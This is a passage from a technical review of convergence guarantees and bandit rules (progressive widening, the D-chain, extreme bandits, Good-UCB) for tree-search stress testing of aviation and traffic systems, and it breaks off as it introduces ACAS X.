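e = (1 / 2p) · (1 − 3 / (10(D − d)))

At the last step of a run, α is 1/7, so a node gets its second action on visit 128 (2⁷) and its third on visit 2,187 (3⁷). At the first step of a 50-step run, α is 1/497, so a node gets its second action on visit 2⁴⁹⁷, a number with 150 digits.

Wang and colleagues' theory suggests much faster widening, but it applies to arms whose rewards don't drift. In a tree, the average for an early action becomes accurate only after the search has explored the choices below it. In the proof, the search therefore visits each early action a vast number of times before adding another action.

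With these settings, the value of the root's most visited action is within a margin of order N^(−1/(10·D)) of the best possible value, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in a power of N. With 50 steps, the exponent in the margin is −1/500, so halving the margin takes 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many runs. Even with five steps, it takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many.

The rate is this slow partly because the proof allows for random outcomes, which a simulator driven by seeds doesn't have. Removing that part of the proof would change the exponent only from −1/500 to about −1/350.

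The search may be faster than the slow bound guarantees. In their experiments, Auger and colleagues replaced the prescribed settings with fixed values of α and e, "quickly tuned by hand", and used rollouts from a policy they had optimised in advance. In a test of balancing a pole on a moving cart, that policy scored −839 on its own, with about a thousandth of a second per action. Adding the tree search raised the score to −13.8. An earlier method, HOLOP, had scored −47.5 with roughly the same amount of computation. The experiments show that this kind of search can work well, but they don't test the rate in the theorem.

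### What a rare failure does to θ

The constant θ depends on how rare the good disturbances are at the hardest node in the tree. Suppose a failure has reward 1 and every safe run has reward 0. If only a fraction q of the disturbances at some node keep a failure possible, a random draw there has probability q of coming within a given margin of the best value, for any margin below 1. The assumption then holds only if θ is at most q.

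A failure can be very rare overall without making θ small. Consider two systems that each fail once in a million runs of 50 steps:

- In one system, a single disturbance with a probability of one in a million causes the failure. At the node where it has to occur, q is one in a million, so θ can be no larger.
- In the other, the failure needs a suitable disturbance at every step, and about 76 per cent of disturbances are suitable each time. Since 0.76⁵⁰ is about one in a million, the failure is equally rare, but θ can be as high as 0.76.

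The theorem therefore favours failures that build up from many fairly ordinary disturbances. Direct Monte Carlo has the same average wait in both systems.

θ does not appear in the rate N^(−1/(10·D)). It affects how many runs the search needs before the rate becomes a reliable guide. In the proof, the chance that none of a node's first M actions comes within Δ of the best value is at most

(1 − θ·Δ^p)^M

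If θ is ten times smaller, the node needs about ten times as many actions to keep this chance the same. At the root of a 50-step tree, the number of actions is N^(1/497), so ten times as many would take 10⁴⁹⁷ times as many visits.

### The convergence claim for AST

Lee and colleagues write that MCTS with progressive widening "converges asymptotically to the optimal solution", citing a 2011 paper by Couëtoux and colleagues. A December 2010 version of that paper does not support the claim. In its conclusion, Couëtoux and colleagues say that there was not yet a formal proof for double widening and call one "the main further work". For ordinary widening, which AST uses, the paper's Trap problem is a counterexample, although it depends on random outcomes that AST's seeds rule out.

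Couëtoux and Teytaud, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, published a proof with Auger in 2013. They wrote that the 2011 paper had proposed double widening with a logarithmic bonus, whereas their proof was for a polynomial bonus. They did not know whether similar results could be derived without a polynomial bonus.

AST does not meet several conditions of their theorem. Its bonus is logarithmic, and its α is 0.85 at every depth. The theorem also requires rewards in a fixed range, but AST's rewards include the log-likelihood of each disturbance, which has no lower limit when disturbances follow a normal distribution. Koren and Kochenderfer used double widening in their crosswalk study but kept the logarithmic bonus.

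A weaker guarantee follows directly from Lee and colleagues' algorithm, although they don't state it. Whenever progressive widening adds a seed at the root, every disturbance in that run is a fresh random draw, so the run is an ordinary direct Monte Carlo run. After N runs, the search has made about 0.5·N^0.85 of these fresh runs, whatever rewards it has seen. If the system fails with probability p per run, the chance that AST has found no failure is therefore at most about

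(1 − p)^(0.5·N^0.85)

This goes to zero as N increases. The same argument works for the best failure if p is the probability that a random run scores within some small margin of the best possible reward. The path AST records therefore converges to the best one, regardless of the exploration bonus.

But this argument gives no reason to prefer AST to direct Monte Carlo. It applies only to the fresh runs, which number about 320 in a search of 2,000 runs and about 63,000 in a search of a million. AST would need about 26 million runs in total to include a million fresh ones. The other runs may well find failures sooner, but no theorem establishes how much they help.

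### A chain that misleads the search

A misleading score can make tree search slower than trying every possible sequence. Coquelin and Munos showed this with an example called the D-chain. Orseau and Munos corrected the calculation in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024).

In terms of stress testing, suppose a failure requires an upward gust at every one of D steps. The first downward gust rules out the failure and fixes the score of the run. With 25 steps, the scores are:

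| Gusts | Score |
|---|---|
| down at once | 0.96 |
| one up, then down | 0.92 |
| two up, then down | 0.88 |
| 24 up, then down | 0 |
| 25 up (the failure) | 1 |

If the score is meant to measure how close a run came to failing, it leads the search away from the failure until the last step. The score for the car that had to go fast and then brake was misleading in a similar way.

Let m_d be the number of runs that have begun with d upward gusts when the search is about to find the failure for the first time. In the next run, the search has to choose "up" at every step. At each step, however, "down" has a better average by at least 1/D, so "up" needs a bonus of at least 1/D to win. With a bonus of N^(1/4)/n^(1/2), this means

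sqrt(sqrt(m_(d−1)) / m_d) ≥ 1/D, so m_(d−1) ≥ (m_d / D²)²

With UCB1's logarithmic bonus, the condition is

sqrt(2 ln m_(d−1) / m_d) ≥ 1/D, so m_(d−1) ≥ exp(m_d / (2D²))

With either bonus, when "down" has the better average, the search can choose "up" only if it has tried "up" no more often than "down". This gives a third condition, m_(d−1) ≥ 2·m_d.

These conditions let us calculate the minimum number of earlier runs by working backwards from the end of the chain. With 25 steps and the polynomial bonus, only one earlier run needs to have reached the last choice. The required number then doubles at each step back, until about a million runs must have begun with four upward gusts. Over the remaining four steps back, the squaring makes the minimum rise faster, to 2.8 million, 20 million, 1.05 billion and 2.8 trillion runs at the root.

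The table gives results from the same method for other lengths. Each figure is a lower bound on the number of runs before the search first finds the failure.

| Steps | Number of sequences | Polynomial bonus | Logarithmic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 460 million |
| 20 | 1 million | 524,000 | more than e^(10¹²) |
| 25 | 34 million | 2.8 trillion | far larger |
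| 30 | 1.1 billion | 10¹¹¹ | far larger |

Orseau and Munos also give a simpler formula for the polynomial bonus, which is weaker but shows how quickly the minimum grows:

2^(2^⌊D − 2 − 4·log₂ D⌋)

This formula gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, for 25 steps and 2¹⁰²⁴ for 32 steps. The paper mistakenly gives 2¹⁰²⁴ for 25 steps. For AST's 50 steps, the formula gives a number with about ten million digits.

The bonus in this calculation has the same form as the one Shah and colleagues used to repair UCT's proof, with its constant set to 1. Their theorem is consistent with the D-chain because the constant hidden in the 1/√N convergence rate can be enormous, so convergence can still take hopelessly long.

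The selection rule of AlphaGo and its successors has the same weakness. Orseau and Munos applied their argument to it, assuming the program's neural network rates both moves as equally promising. With 20 steps and a typical constant, their formula gives a minimum of 2²⁵⁶ runs, or about 10⁷⁷.

Coquelin and Munos proposed safer rules, but these give up much of the advantage of a tree. One rule makes the bonus larger near the root, by a factor of about 2.4 for every remaining step. Another, called Flat-UCB, treats each complete sequence as a separate arm. Its regret is at most proportional to 2^D/Δ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where Δ is now the gap between the best and second-best sequences. With 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences. When a single failing sequence could be anywhere, no method can avoid regret of this order, but UCT can do far worse on the D-chain.

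The lower bound doesn't apply to a search that never repeats a finished path. If every run ends at its first downward gust, a 25-step chain has only 26 possible paths, so such a search finds the failure within 26 runs. Orseau and Munos therefore suggest a version in which the tree continues forever, so the search has to revisit the same nodes. Stress tests with continuous disturbances are closer to this version. A tester could easily exclude every list of seeds already tried, but countless others would still give almost the same result.

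Progressive widening gives AST some protection because it forces the search to keep making new starts, however unpromising they look. If upward and downward gusts are equally likely, a fresh run in a 25-step chain fails with a probability of 1 in 34 million. With the aircraft settings, AST takes about 1.6 billion runs in total to make 34 million fresh ones. That is a long search, but far shorter than the minimum of 2.8 trillion runs for the polynomial bonus.

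### Guarantees that rely on smoothness

If similar disturbances have similar effects, the search can use one result to learn about a range of them. *X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, 2011) used this idea in a bandit rule called hierarchical optimistic optimisation (HOO). HOO repeatedly halves the range of actions and scores each part by its average reward, plus an exploration bonus and an allowance for how much the reward could vary within that part. For gusts between −10 and 10 metres per second, it would first compare downward gusts with upward ones, then divide the more promising half more finely.

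*POLY-HOOT*, by Mao, Zhang and colleagues, applies HOO with a polynomial bonus at every node of a search tree. It proves that the search converges to within any margin the user chooses when actions are continuous and transitions are deterministic. The theorem assumes that an action close to the best one has almost the same value. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) extends the guarantee to random transitions under a similar smoothness assumption.

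In Mao and colleagues' theorem, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−ζ), where ζ is less than 1/2. This looks much better than Auger and colleagues' N^(−1/500), but ζ also depends on the number of steps. Substituting the paper's parameters into each other shows that ζ cannot exceed the following values:

| Steps | Upper limit on ζ | Exponent in Auger and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
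| 2 | 1/6 | 1/20 |
| 3 | 1/42 | 1/30 |
| 4 | 1/1,806 | 1/40 |
| 5 | 1/3,263,442 | 1/50 |

The limit on ζ shrinks so quickly because each additional step roughly squares it. From three steps onwards, POLY-HOOT has the slower guaranteed rate, even though its assumption about actions is stronger.

POLY-HOOT did better in practice than this suggests. Mao and colleagues compared it with three other methods on control tasks, averaging over 40 runs. In a simulated lunar landing, POLY-HOOT scored −3 on average, HOOT, the original version with a logarithmic bonus, scored −23, and Auger and colleagues' method scored −43. Mao and colleagues attribute the advantage over HOOT to the polynomial bonus, because this task has a deep search and rare, large rewards. Failure search has both features. However, scores varied so much between runs that POLY-HOOT's 20-point lead over HOOT is only about one and a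 half times its standard error. The evidence that POLY-HOOT beat Auger and colleagues' method is stronger.

HOO's smoothness assumption does not hold for the seed-based version of AST, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. So HOO, like Voronoi widening, needs a simulator that accepts the disturbances themselves.

Even then, the reward may not be smooth near the most likely failure. That failure often lies at the edge of the set of failures, because a gust just strong enough to cause a near mid-air collision is usually more likely than a stronger one. If the last gust is slightly weaker, the aircraft may pass 101 feet apart vertically instead of 99, and the run no longer counts as a failure. It loses the event reward and, if the miss distance is in feet, receives a penalty of at least 101 points. Later gusts can make up for such a small change early in a run, so the jump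 in reward mainly affects the last few steps. Testers can't simply remove the jump, because it makes a failure score higher than a more likely near miss.

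## Should the search favour the average outcome, the extreme one or the new one?

UCB1 is designed to achieve a good average reward, but a tester wants to find one severe or likely failure, or many different ones. Other branches of bandit theory fit these goals better. Before the first failure, the best run so far is often a better guide than the average if near misses give some warning. Once a failure has been found, a tester who wants variety needs a rule that rewards finding new ones.

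### When the better average hides the failure

Suppose that in the toy encounter the search chooses only the first gust, and the rest are random. After an upward gust the aircraft always pass between 300 and 500 feet apart, 400 on average. After a downward gust every distance from 0 to 2,400 feet is equally likely, so the average is 1,200. A pass within 100 feet counts as a failure. The upward branch has the higher average reward, −4 compared with about −12, but it never produces a failure, while the downward branch produces one in every 24 runs on average.

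The rewards span 24 points, so Hoeffding's inequality requires an exploration constant c of about 34. With that value, UCB1 gives "down" about 85 of 2,000 runs, which produce three or four failures on average. Giving "down" all 2,000 runs would produce about 83 failures. With c = 10, "down" gets only about ten runs, and there is a 65 per cent chance that none of them fails. UCB1 is working as designed, because each "down" run lowers the total reward by 8 points on average.

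Averaging also hides a failure that the search has already found. Suppose the first 23 "down" runs average −12 and the 24th is a direct hit with a reward of 0. The branch's average rises only to −11.5, so "up" still leads by 7.5 points. AST keeps the failing path in a separate record, but the search goes back to "up" instead of looking for a more likely failure nearby.

A large event reward can correct the ranking. In this example, a reward of about 200 points per failure would lift the "down" average above the "up" average. If "down" failed only once in 10,000 runs, the reward would have to be about 80,000 points, and c would have to be correspondingly larger.

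A deeper tree also helps, because the search can learn which later gusts bring the aircraft together. As it concentrates on those gusts, the average for "down" rises, so UCT eventually finds the right branch. But it can learn this only from runs below "down", and it tries few of them because the average is poor.

### Judging only the final choice

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) studies a gambler who practises for free and then has to name one arm. In the paper's example of a trial on severely ill patients, every poor treatment does harm, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A company testing face creams, by contrast, cares only about the cream it finally sells.

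Bubeck and colleagues use simple regret, the gap between the true mean of the best arm and the true mean of the arm the gambler names. The idea came from Go programs, where simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one. They concluded that cumulative regret was probably the wrong basis for searches such as UCT. A search one step deep is a pure exploration problem in this sense, as *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) also notes.

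Their main theorem shows that the two goals conflict. Suppose a rule keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times ε(n) for every set of arms that pay 0 or 1. Take any three or more such arms with different success rates, all below 1. For at least one ordering of these arms, the expected simple regret after n pulls is at least

(Δ/2)·exp(−D·ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best two arms and D is a constant that depends on the arms. For UCB1, ε(n) is ln n, so the bound becomes (Δ/2)·n^(−D), which shrinks only polynomially. Pulling K arms equally often and naming the one with the best average does better in the long run. Its simple regret is at most the sum, over the worse arms, of Δᵢ·exp(−Δᵢ²·n/K), where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm.

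The proof considers the case where the best arm and the worst arm have both returned no reward so far, so the results don't show which is which. A rule with low regret soon stops pulling arms that look bad, so it rarely collects the data needed to distinguish them. In failure search, nearly every branch has returned no reward for nearly all of the search.

Identifying the riskier arm can take far fewer runs than the bounds suggest. After 5,000 runs of each of the earlier two disturbances, whose failure probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0001, the riskier one will have failed more often in about 97 per cent of cases. The exponential bound is still close to its starting value then, because it must also hold for rewards as variable as a fair coin.

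*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a middle course called Successive Rejects. In each of K − 1 phases, it pulls the remaining arms equally often and then drops the one with the worst average. Its simple regret shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the worse arms.

The theorem doesn't mean that a stress test should spread its runs evenly over its seeds, because it matters only when n is large. Bubeck and colleagues simulated 20 arms, averaging over 10,000 repetitions, and found that UCB-style rules had lower simple regret than even sampling at moderate n. The advantage of even sampling didn't appear in the range they plotted, and they note that for large n simple regret is often too small for a computer to represent. A search with 320 seeds and 2,000 runs has far too few runs for the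 theorem to matter.

Simple regret also ranks arms by their means, so in the toy encounter a perfect pure explorer would recommend "up", the branch that never fails. Simple regret suits a tester who scores runs only by whether they fail and wants to know which condition fails most often.

### Judging only the best run

AST returns the best single run, so a measure based on the largest reward fits it better. Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, had a similar problem in mind: finding a compromised computer on a network by looking for the one that opens the most connections at once. They define extreme regret as

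max over arms k of E[largest of n rewards from arm k] − E[largest of the n rewards collected]

The first term is what an oracle would get by pulling the best arm every time. By this measure, "down" is the better branch of the toy encounter, because the closest of 20 "down" runs comes within about 114 feet on average, compared with about 310 feet for "up".

The closest pass also often identifies the dangerous branch before any failure. After 20 runs of each branch, there is a 93 per cent chance that "down" has the closest pass, and a 43 per cent chance that none of the 20 "down" runs has failed yet.

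ExtremeHunter, the rule Carpentier and Valko propose, estimates how large the best reward from each arm is likely to be. It assumes that the chance of a reward above x is close to C·x^(−α) when x is large, with an error of at most C′·x^(−α(1+β)). This is called a second-order Pareto tail. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large rewards. For α above 1, the expected largest of n rewards is about

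(C·n)^(1/α)·Γ(1 − 1/α)

where Γ is the gamma function. With α = 2, a hundred times as many pulls make the expected maximum ten times as large. With α = 4, they make it only about three times as large.

The rule first pulls every arm a set number of times. It then estimates α and C for each arm, adds a margin for error to both estimates, puts them into the formula and pulls the arm with the highest result. Like UCB1, it ranks arms by an optimistic estimate, but of the expected maximum instead of the mean. The gambler has to supply a lower limit b on β, since no method can learn β from the data in this setting.

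In the long run, extreme regret after n pulls, as a fraction of the oracle's expected maximum, is at most a constant times n^(−b/((b+1)α)), where α is the best arm's value. With b = 1 and α = 2, this bound after a million pulls is about 3 per cent times an unknown constant.

Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017), in *Max K-armed bandit*, tightened this bound. They also showed that, for a large enough budget, ExtremeHunter almost certainly settles on the best arm as soon as the opening phase ends. Their simpler version, ExtremeETC, therefore chooses an arm at that point and keeps it. This cuts the computing time for the estimates from the order of n² to a power of ln n.

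But the opening phase is long. In theory it takes a constant times (ln n)^(2(2b+1)/b) pulls of each arm, where n is the total budget of pulls. With b = 1 and n = 1 million, and leaving out the constant, this is about 7 million pulls per arm, which is more than the whole budget.

A second idea in the same paper is easier to apply to a stress test. Achab and colleagues ignore differences among rewards below a high threshold, then run an ordinary bandit rule on the resulting rewards. If the toy encounter records every distance above 300 feet as 300, "up" averages −3 and "down" about −2.8, so even UCB1 favours "down", the correct branch. Setting the threshold is difficult because it requires some knowledge of how far apart the tails are.

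### Comparing tails without fitting a formula

A simpler rule would pull the arm with the largest reward so far. This favours arms that have been pulled more often, because their maximum has had more chances to grow. Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky (2021), in *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics*, correct for this with the Max-Median rule.

Let m be the number of pulls of the least-pulled arm. One way to score an arm is to take every possible set of m of its rewards, find the largest reward in each set, and take the median of those maxima. Bhatt and colleagues show that a score requiring much less computation gives nearly the same result. If an arm has had n pulls, its score is its (n/m)th largest reward, rounding n/m up. For example, if the least-pulled arm has had 100 pulls, its score is its largest reward, while the score of an arm with 1,000 pulls is its tenth-largest.

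Max-Median pulls the arm with the highest score but sometimes picks an arm at random instead, with a probability that shrinks over time. The theory covers tails that fall like a·exp(−λx) or like a·x^(−λ), and the gambler does not need to know a or λ. For exponential tails, extreme regret shrinks to zero. For polynomial tails, the ratio of the expected maximum to the oracle's approaches one, and the difference between them also shrinks to zero under an extra condition.

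Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, found that comparing two arms by their single largest rewards is unreliable, even when both are pulled equally often, because one lucky draw can decide the result. Their statistic, the quantile of maxima (QoMax), splits an arm's rewards into batches, finds the largest in each and takes the median or another quantile of these maxima. Once the batches are large enough, the chance of ranking two arms wrongly shrinks exponentially with the number of batches.

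QoMax needs only a mild assumption about the tails. Beyond some level, the best arm must always be more likely than any other to exceed a given reward, by at least some fixed factor above 1. Baudry and colleagues built two rules on it:

- QoMax-ETC samples every arm equally and then commits to the winner. Its extreme regret shrinks to zero under this assumption and a further mild condition on the best arm.
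- QoMax-SDA keeps comparing the most-pulled arm with its rivals on equal amounts of data, and doesn't need to know the budget in advance. Its proofs cover exponential and polynomial tails.

One experiment used five arms with Pareto rewards, with α ranging from 1.1 to 2.3, and gave each rule 50,000 pulls. In 99 per cent of 10,000 repetitions, QoMax-SDA pulled the best arm at least 20,000 times. Max-Median pulled it fewer than 35 times in at least a quarter of them. Both QoMax rules also beat ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC, even though the rewards fitted those two rules' assumptions. In another, harder test, the order was reversed.

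Max-Median probably has bad runs because it explores less and less over time. With the setting used here, it pulls a random arm at time t with probability 1/(t + 1). Over 50,000 pulls with five arms, that averages about two random pulls per arm, so an arm with an unlucky start has almost no chance to recover. Baudry and colleagues also point to a possible flaw in Max-Median's proof.

### What no rule can guarantee

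All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the tail. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015), in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, proved that some assumption is unavoidable. They compare a rule with an oracle that always pulls the single best arm. If the rule needs T′ pulls to reach the same expected best result that the oracle reaches in T pulls, the rule's extreme regret is T′/T, where 1 is a perfect score.

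Pulling K arms in turn gives a ratio of about K, since each arm gets 1/K of the pulls. By the theorem, for every rule there are K arms for which the ratio keeps returning to roughly K or more, however long the search goes on. So without assumptions, no rule is guaranteed to do better than taking turns.

The proof uses a series of outcomes, each better and far rarer than the last, and assigns each one to a random arm. Finding one outcome gives no information about which arm holds the next, so the search has to start again across all K arms. A system whose failures have unrelated causes could behave similarly.

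When only the most extreme result counts, a mixture of arms can beat every single arm, which cannot happen in an ordinary bandit problem. Suppose a tester has two runs and wants the smallest miss distance. One disturbance always gives a miss of 500 feet. Another gives a direct hit one time in four and a miss of 1,000 feet otherwise. The expected best distance is 500 feet if the tester uses the first disturbance twice, about 563 feet if they use the second twice, and 375 feet if they use each once.

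Extreme-bandit theory helps little when the simulator returns only pass or fail. If a failure scores 1 and every other run scores 0, the largest reward is 0 until the first failure and 1 afterwards. Carpentier and Valko's extreme regret then shrinks to zero for any rule that keeps trying every arm, as Nishihara and colleagues point out for bounded rewards in general. Safe runs also give no tail to estimate, because they all score 0.

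The delay before the first failure can still be long. If one arm in ten fails once in 1,000 runs and the others never fail, a tester who knows which arm can fail waits 1,000 runs on average. Without that knowledge, the average wait is about 10,000 runs, and no rule for choosing arms can shorten it.

The usual AST reward can take many values, but it is bounded above because the event reward is fixed, the miss distance can only subtract from the total, and the log-likelihood of a normally distributed disturbance has a maximum. The theorems for ExtremeHunter, Max-Median and QoMax concern rewards without an upper limit.

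This problem can be avoided when the reward depends only on the miss distance, d. Max-Median's scores and QoMax use only the order of the rewards, so they give the same ranking for −d as for 1/d, which has no upper limit. If the aircraft can pass at any small distance in a plane, the chance that they pass within a distance r is roughly proportional to r². The reward 1/d then has a polynomial tail with an exponent of 2 on every arm, and the tails differ only by a constant factor. QoMax's assumption allows this case, but the basic version of Max-Median requires the best arm to have a different exponent from the others.

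QoMax therefore looks like the best match for miss distance, and changing the units from feet to kilometres would not affect it. However, it needs a good number of runs per arm, so it could help a tester choose among a few types of encounter, but not among 320 seeds with six runs each.

### Looking for failures not yet seen

A tester who already has one failure may value a different one more than a worse one. Operators of electrical grids, for example, have to check which of perhaps more than 100,000 possible faults could bring down the network, with at most tens of minutes for simulations. One approach draws faults from a probability distribution that favours dangerous ones. But any such distribution depends on engineering choices and usually favours only some of the dangerous faults, so it makes sense to build several and divide the draws between them.

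Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, turned this into a variant of the bandit problem. Each distribution is an "expert", and each request to an expert returns one random item. The goal is to find as many different dangerous items as possible, so repeats don't count. The best expert is the one most likely to return a dangerous item that the search has not seen yet.

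That probability concerns items that have never appeared, but it is possible to estimate it. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Suppose a dangerous item x has probability P(x) on each draw. It stays unseen for n draws with probability (1 − P(x))^n, so the expected total probability of the unseen items is the sum over x of

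P(x)·(1 − P(x))^n

The chance of seeing x exactly once in n draws is n·P(x)·(1 − P(x))^(n−1). Dividing by n and adding up over x gives almost the same sum, with an exponent of n − 1 instead of n. The two differ by at most 1/n. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen probability is therefore

(number of dangerous items seen exactly once) / n

If 1,000 draws have produced 12 different dangerous faults, five of them only once, the chance that the next draw reveals a new one is about 0.5 per cent. If each of the 12 has appeared several times, the estimate is zero.

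Good-UCB adds an exploration bonus and requests an item from the expert with the highest value of

(items seen exactly once, and only from this expert) / n + C·sqrt(ln(4t) / n)

where n is the number of requests to that expert, t is the total number of requests, and the count includes only dangerous items. When an item turns up a second time, it drops out of the count and the expert's score falls. The rule therefore moves away from an expert that keeps returning the same failures.

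Bubeck and colleagues compared Good-UCB with an oracle that always knows which expert has the most items left to find. If no dangerous item belongs to more than one of the K experts, Good-UCB's expected shortfall after t requests is at most about 17·sqrt(K·t·ln t) items, plus smaller terms. For seven experts and a million requests, the bound is about 167,000 items. If only one request in a thousand returns anything dangerous, the whole search can find at most about 1,000 items, so the bound gives no information.

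The bound does not account for the fact that an item the search misses can still be found later, whereas a gambler who pulls the wrong arm loses that reward for good. A bad choice therefore leaves better opportunities for the next one, and the gap to the all-knowing oracle strategy eventually closes. The paper's second theorem uses this to show that Good-UCB's waiting times are only slightly longer than the oracle's.

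The theorem gives a clear result in a special case where each expert chooses uniformly among its own N items and N is very large. Let qᵢ be the share of expert i's items that are dangerous. To reduce the undiscovered dangerous share to λ on every expert, Good-UCB needs about

N × (sum of ln(qᵢ/λ) over the experts with qᵢ above λ)

requests, which is the best possible. Taking turns needs about N·K·ln(q₁/λ), where q₁ is the largest share. An earlier version of the paper shows that an oracle could do equally well in this limit by fixing the number of requests to each expert in advance.

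In the main simulation, the dangerous shares of the seven experts halved from one expert to the next, from 51.2 per cent down to 0.8 per cent. For λ = 1.6 per cent, the formulas give 10.4·N requests for Good-UCB and 24.3·N for taking turns. Good-UCB clearly beat taking turns even with a few hundred items per expert. It was well behind the oracle with few items, but came close to it with 10,000.

Another simulation violated all the theory's assumptions. Five experts drew whole numbers from overlapping distributions with means from 100 to 900, and the "dangerous" items were the prime numbers. Throughout the run, Good-UCB again found more primes than taking turns among the experts did. The theoretical value of C is above 4, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0.02 seemed to help, because the primes still to be found made up a small share of the draws.

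This problem of scale is severe when failures are rare. After 1,000 draws, the error margin proved for the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.16 at 95 per cent confidence, while the estimate in the example above was 0.005. Reducing the margin to 0.005 would take about a million draws. Bubeck and colleagues suggest that a tighter inequality may be possible, much as KL-UCB improves on UCB1.

Overlap between experts can also make the oracle's greedy choice wrong. Suppose the first expert always returns fault A. The second returns A or B with probability 2/5 each and otherwise something harmless, and the third does the same with A and C. With two requests, the greedy choice is the first expert followed by either of the others, which finds 1.40 distinct faults on average. Using the second and third experts instead finds 1.44.

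To use Good-UCB in a stress test with continuous disturbances, the tester first has to group failures into kinds. Otherwise no failure repeats exactly, so each counts as seen once and the estimate of unseen probability is just the failure rate. Two collisions might count as the same kind if the same aircraft climbed and the same alert came too late. Very fine groups make every failure look new, while very coarse ones lead the search away from a branch that still holds different problems.

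### Maxima inside the tree

The simplest way to favour extreme outcomes in a search tree is to change the backup step so that each node stores the best reward seen below it instead of the average. Zhang and colleagues' two-layer falsifier does this with robustness values.

In the toy encounter, "up" cannot score better than −3. The "down" branch exceeds that score after eight runs on average and then stays ahead. A direct hit raises its value to 0, and further uneventful runs cannot lower it.

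Using the maximum doesn't help find the first failure if failures come without warning. Suppose one "down" run in 24 is a direct hit and the rest all miss by exactly 1,200 feet. Until the first hit, the maximum score for "down" is 9 points below that for "up". The long-run averages differ by only 7.5 points, so a search based on maxima would take longer to find its first failure than one based on averages, though it would then exploit that failure much faster.

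Random noise is a greater danger. Suppose one branch always scores −3, and another has a true value of −5 plus normally distributed simulator noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 runs, the second branch's best score is about −2.5, so it looks better than the first. Comparing averages would rank the two correctly. A planner that chooses by the best score assumes good luck in events it cannot control. For example, a rover crossing a minefield would plan its route as if no mine would explode.

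In AST the seeds fix the noise, so the best reward can be reproduced by replaying the same seeds. The maximum therefore accurately records the best result the search has found below a node, but it can still be a poor guide to what the search has yet to find there.

This is because branches get very different numbers of visits. If two identical branches have rollouts with normally distributed rewards, the best reward is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean after ten visits and about 3.2 after 1,000. The branch with 1,000 visits looks better only because it has been visited more, and so it attracts still more visits. Max-Median's correction would remove most of this bias by comparing that branch's hundredth-best reward, about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, with the other branch's best.

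UCB1's bonus loses its justification when the search favours the maximum outcome, because it is derived from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average. An impossibility result by Nishihara and colleagues implies that no similar bonus for maxima can work for every distribution. A tester who switches to maxima therefore has to tune the bonus by experiment or assume something about the distribution's tail.

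A bonus for new kinds of failure can also mislead a search that scores branches by their maximum. The first collision of some kind may earn 10 extra points and later ones nothing. The branch's maximum keeps those 10 points forever, so the search keeps returning to it after the failure is no longer new. An average would decline as later collisions earned no bonus. Good-UCB avoids the problem by recalculating its counts after every request.

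### Many different crashes in Hong Kong traffic

In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, Li, Deng and Sun (2026) added a diversity bonus to a tree search for traffic collisions. They imported street maps of four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong into SUMO, an open traffic simulator. The search controls the steering and acceleration of one vehicle, and the others react according to a standard model of how drivers follow the car ahead.

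The reward adds points for a collision, with a bonus if the collision differs from earlier ones. It subtracts points for harsh acceleration, sharp turns, drifting out of the lane, and behavior that is unrealistic by standard traffic-safety measures.

The search also switches between two ways of choosing a branch. It normally uses the upper confidence bound, as UCT does. Once it is deep enough in the tree, or once a node and all its children have had enough visits, it uses the lower confidence bound instead:

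average reward − c·sqrt(ln N / n)

Using the lower confidence bound turns the exploration bonus into a penalty for uncertainty. If two branches have the same average, one after 100 visits and the other after 4, the upper bound favours the less-visited branch by about 0.86·c, and the lower bound favours the more-visited one by the same amount. Li and colleagues use the lower bound to pick moves that do well even on a pessimistic estimate. This makes the search more repetitive, so any push for variety has to come from the diversity bonus and from the earlier choices made with the upper bound.

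They tested the method in 2,000 runs, comparing it with a version that lacked the multi-objective terms.

| | Without multi-objective terms | Full method | Vehicle drives normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that caused a collision | 75.6% | 85% | 0% |
| New collision trajectories per search | 381 | 428 | 0 |

The extra terms increased the number of collisions, which is surprising because one might expect penalties for unrealistic driving to rule some out. The penalties may have guided the search before its first collision, much as a miss distance does. The comparison changes the reward but not the selection rule, so it does not test whether switching between the two bounds helped.

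The extra terms also narrowed the range of manoeuvres even as the number of new trajectories rose, so the higher count may overstate the gain in variety. Without these terms, the search used all kinds of dangerous manoeuvres almost equally, but adding them made it rely mostly on hard braking, which Li and colleagues regard as closer to how real collisions happen. Two hard-braking crashes at slightly different speeds can be different trajectories and still expose the same weakness, so a tester who wants to know how many weaknesses the search has found would need to count kinds of crash instead.

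## How well has the method worked on real systems?

Tree search has found failures in two pieces of aviation software, the ACAS X collision avoidance system and a flight planner, both while they were under development. In both, it found far more failures than direct Monte Carlo did. It is much less clear how much the exploration bonus or progressive widening contributed, because researchers have almost never varied either one separately.

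### Near collisions in ACAS X

ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large aircraft carry. Both track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tell the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

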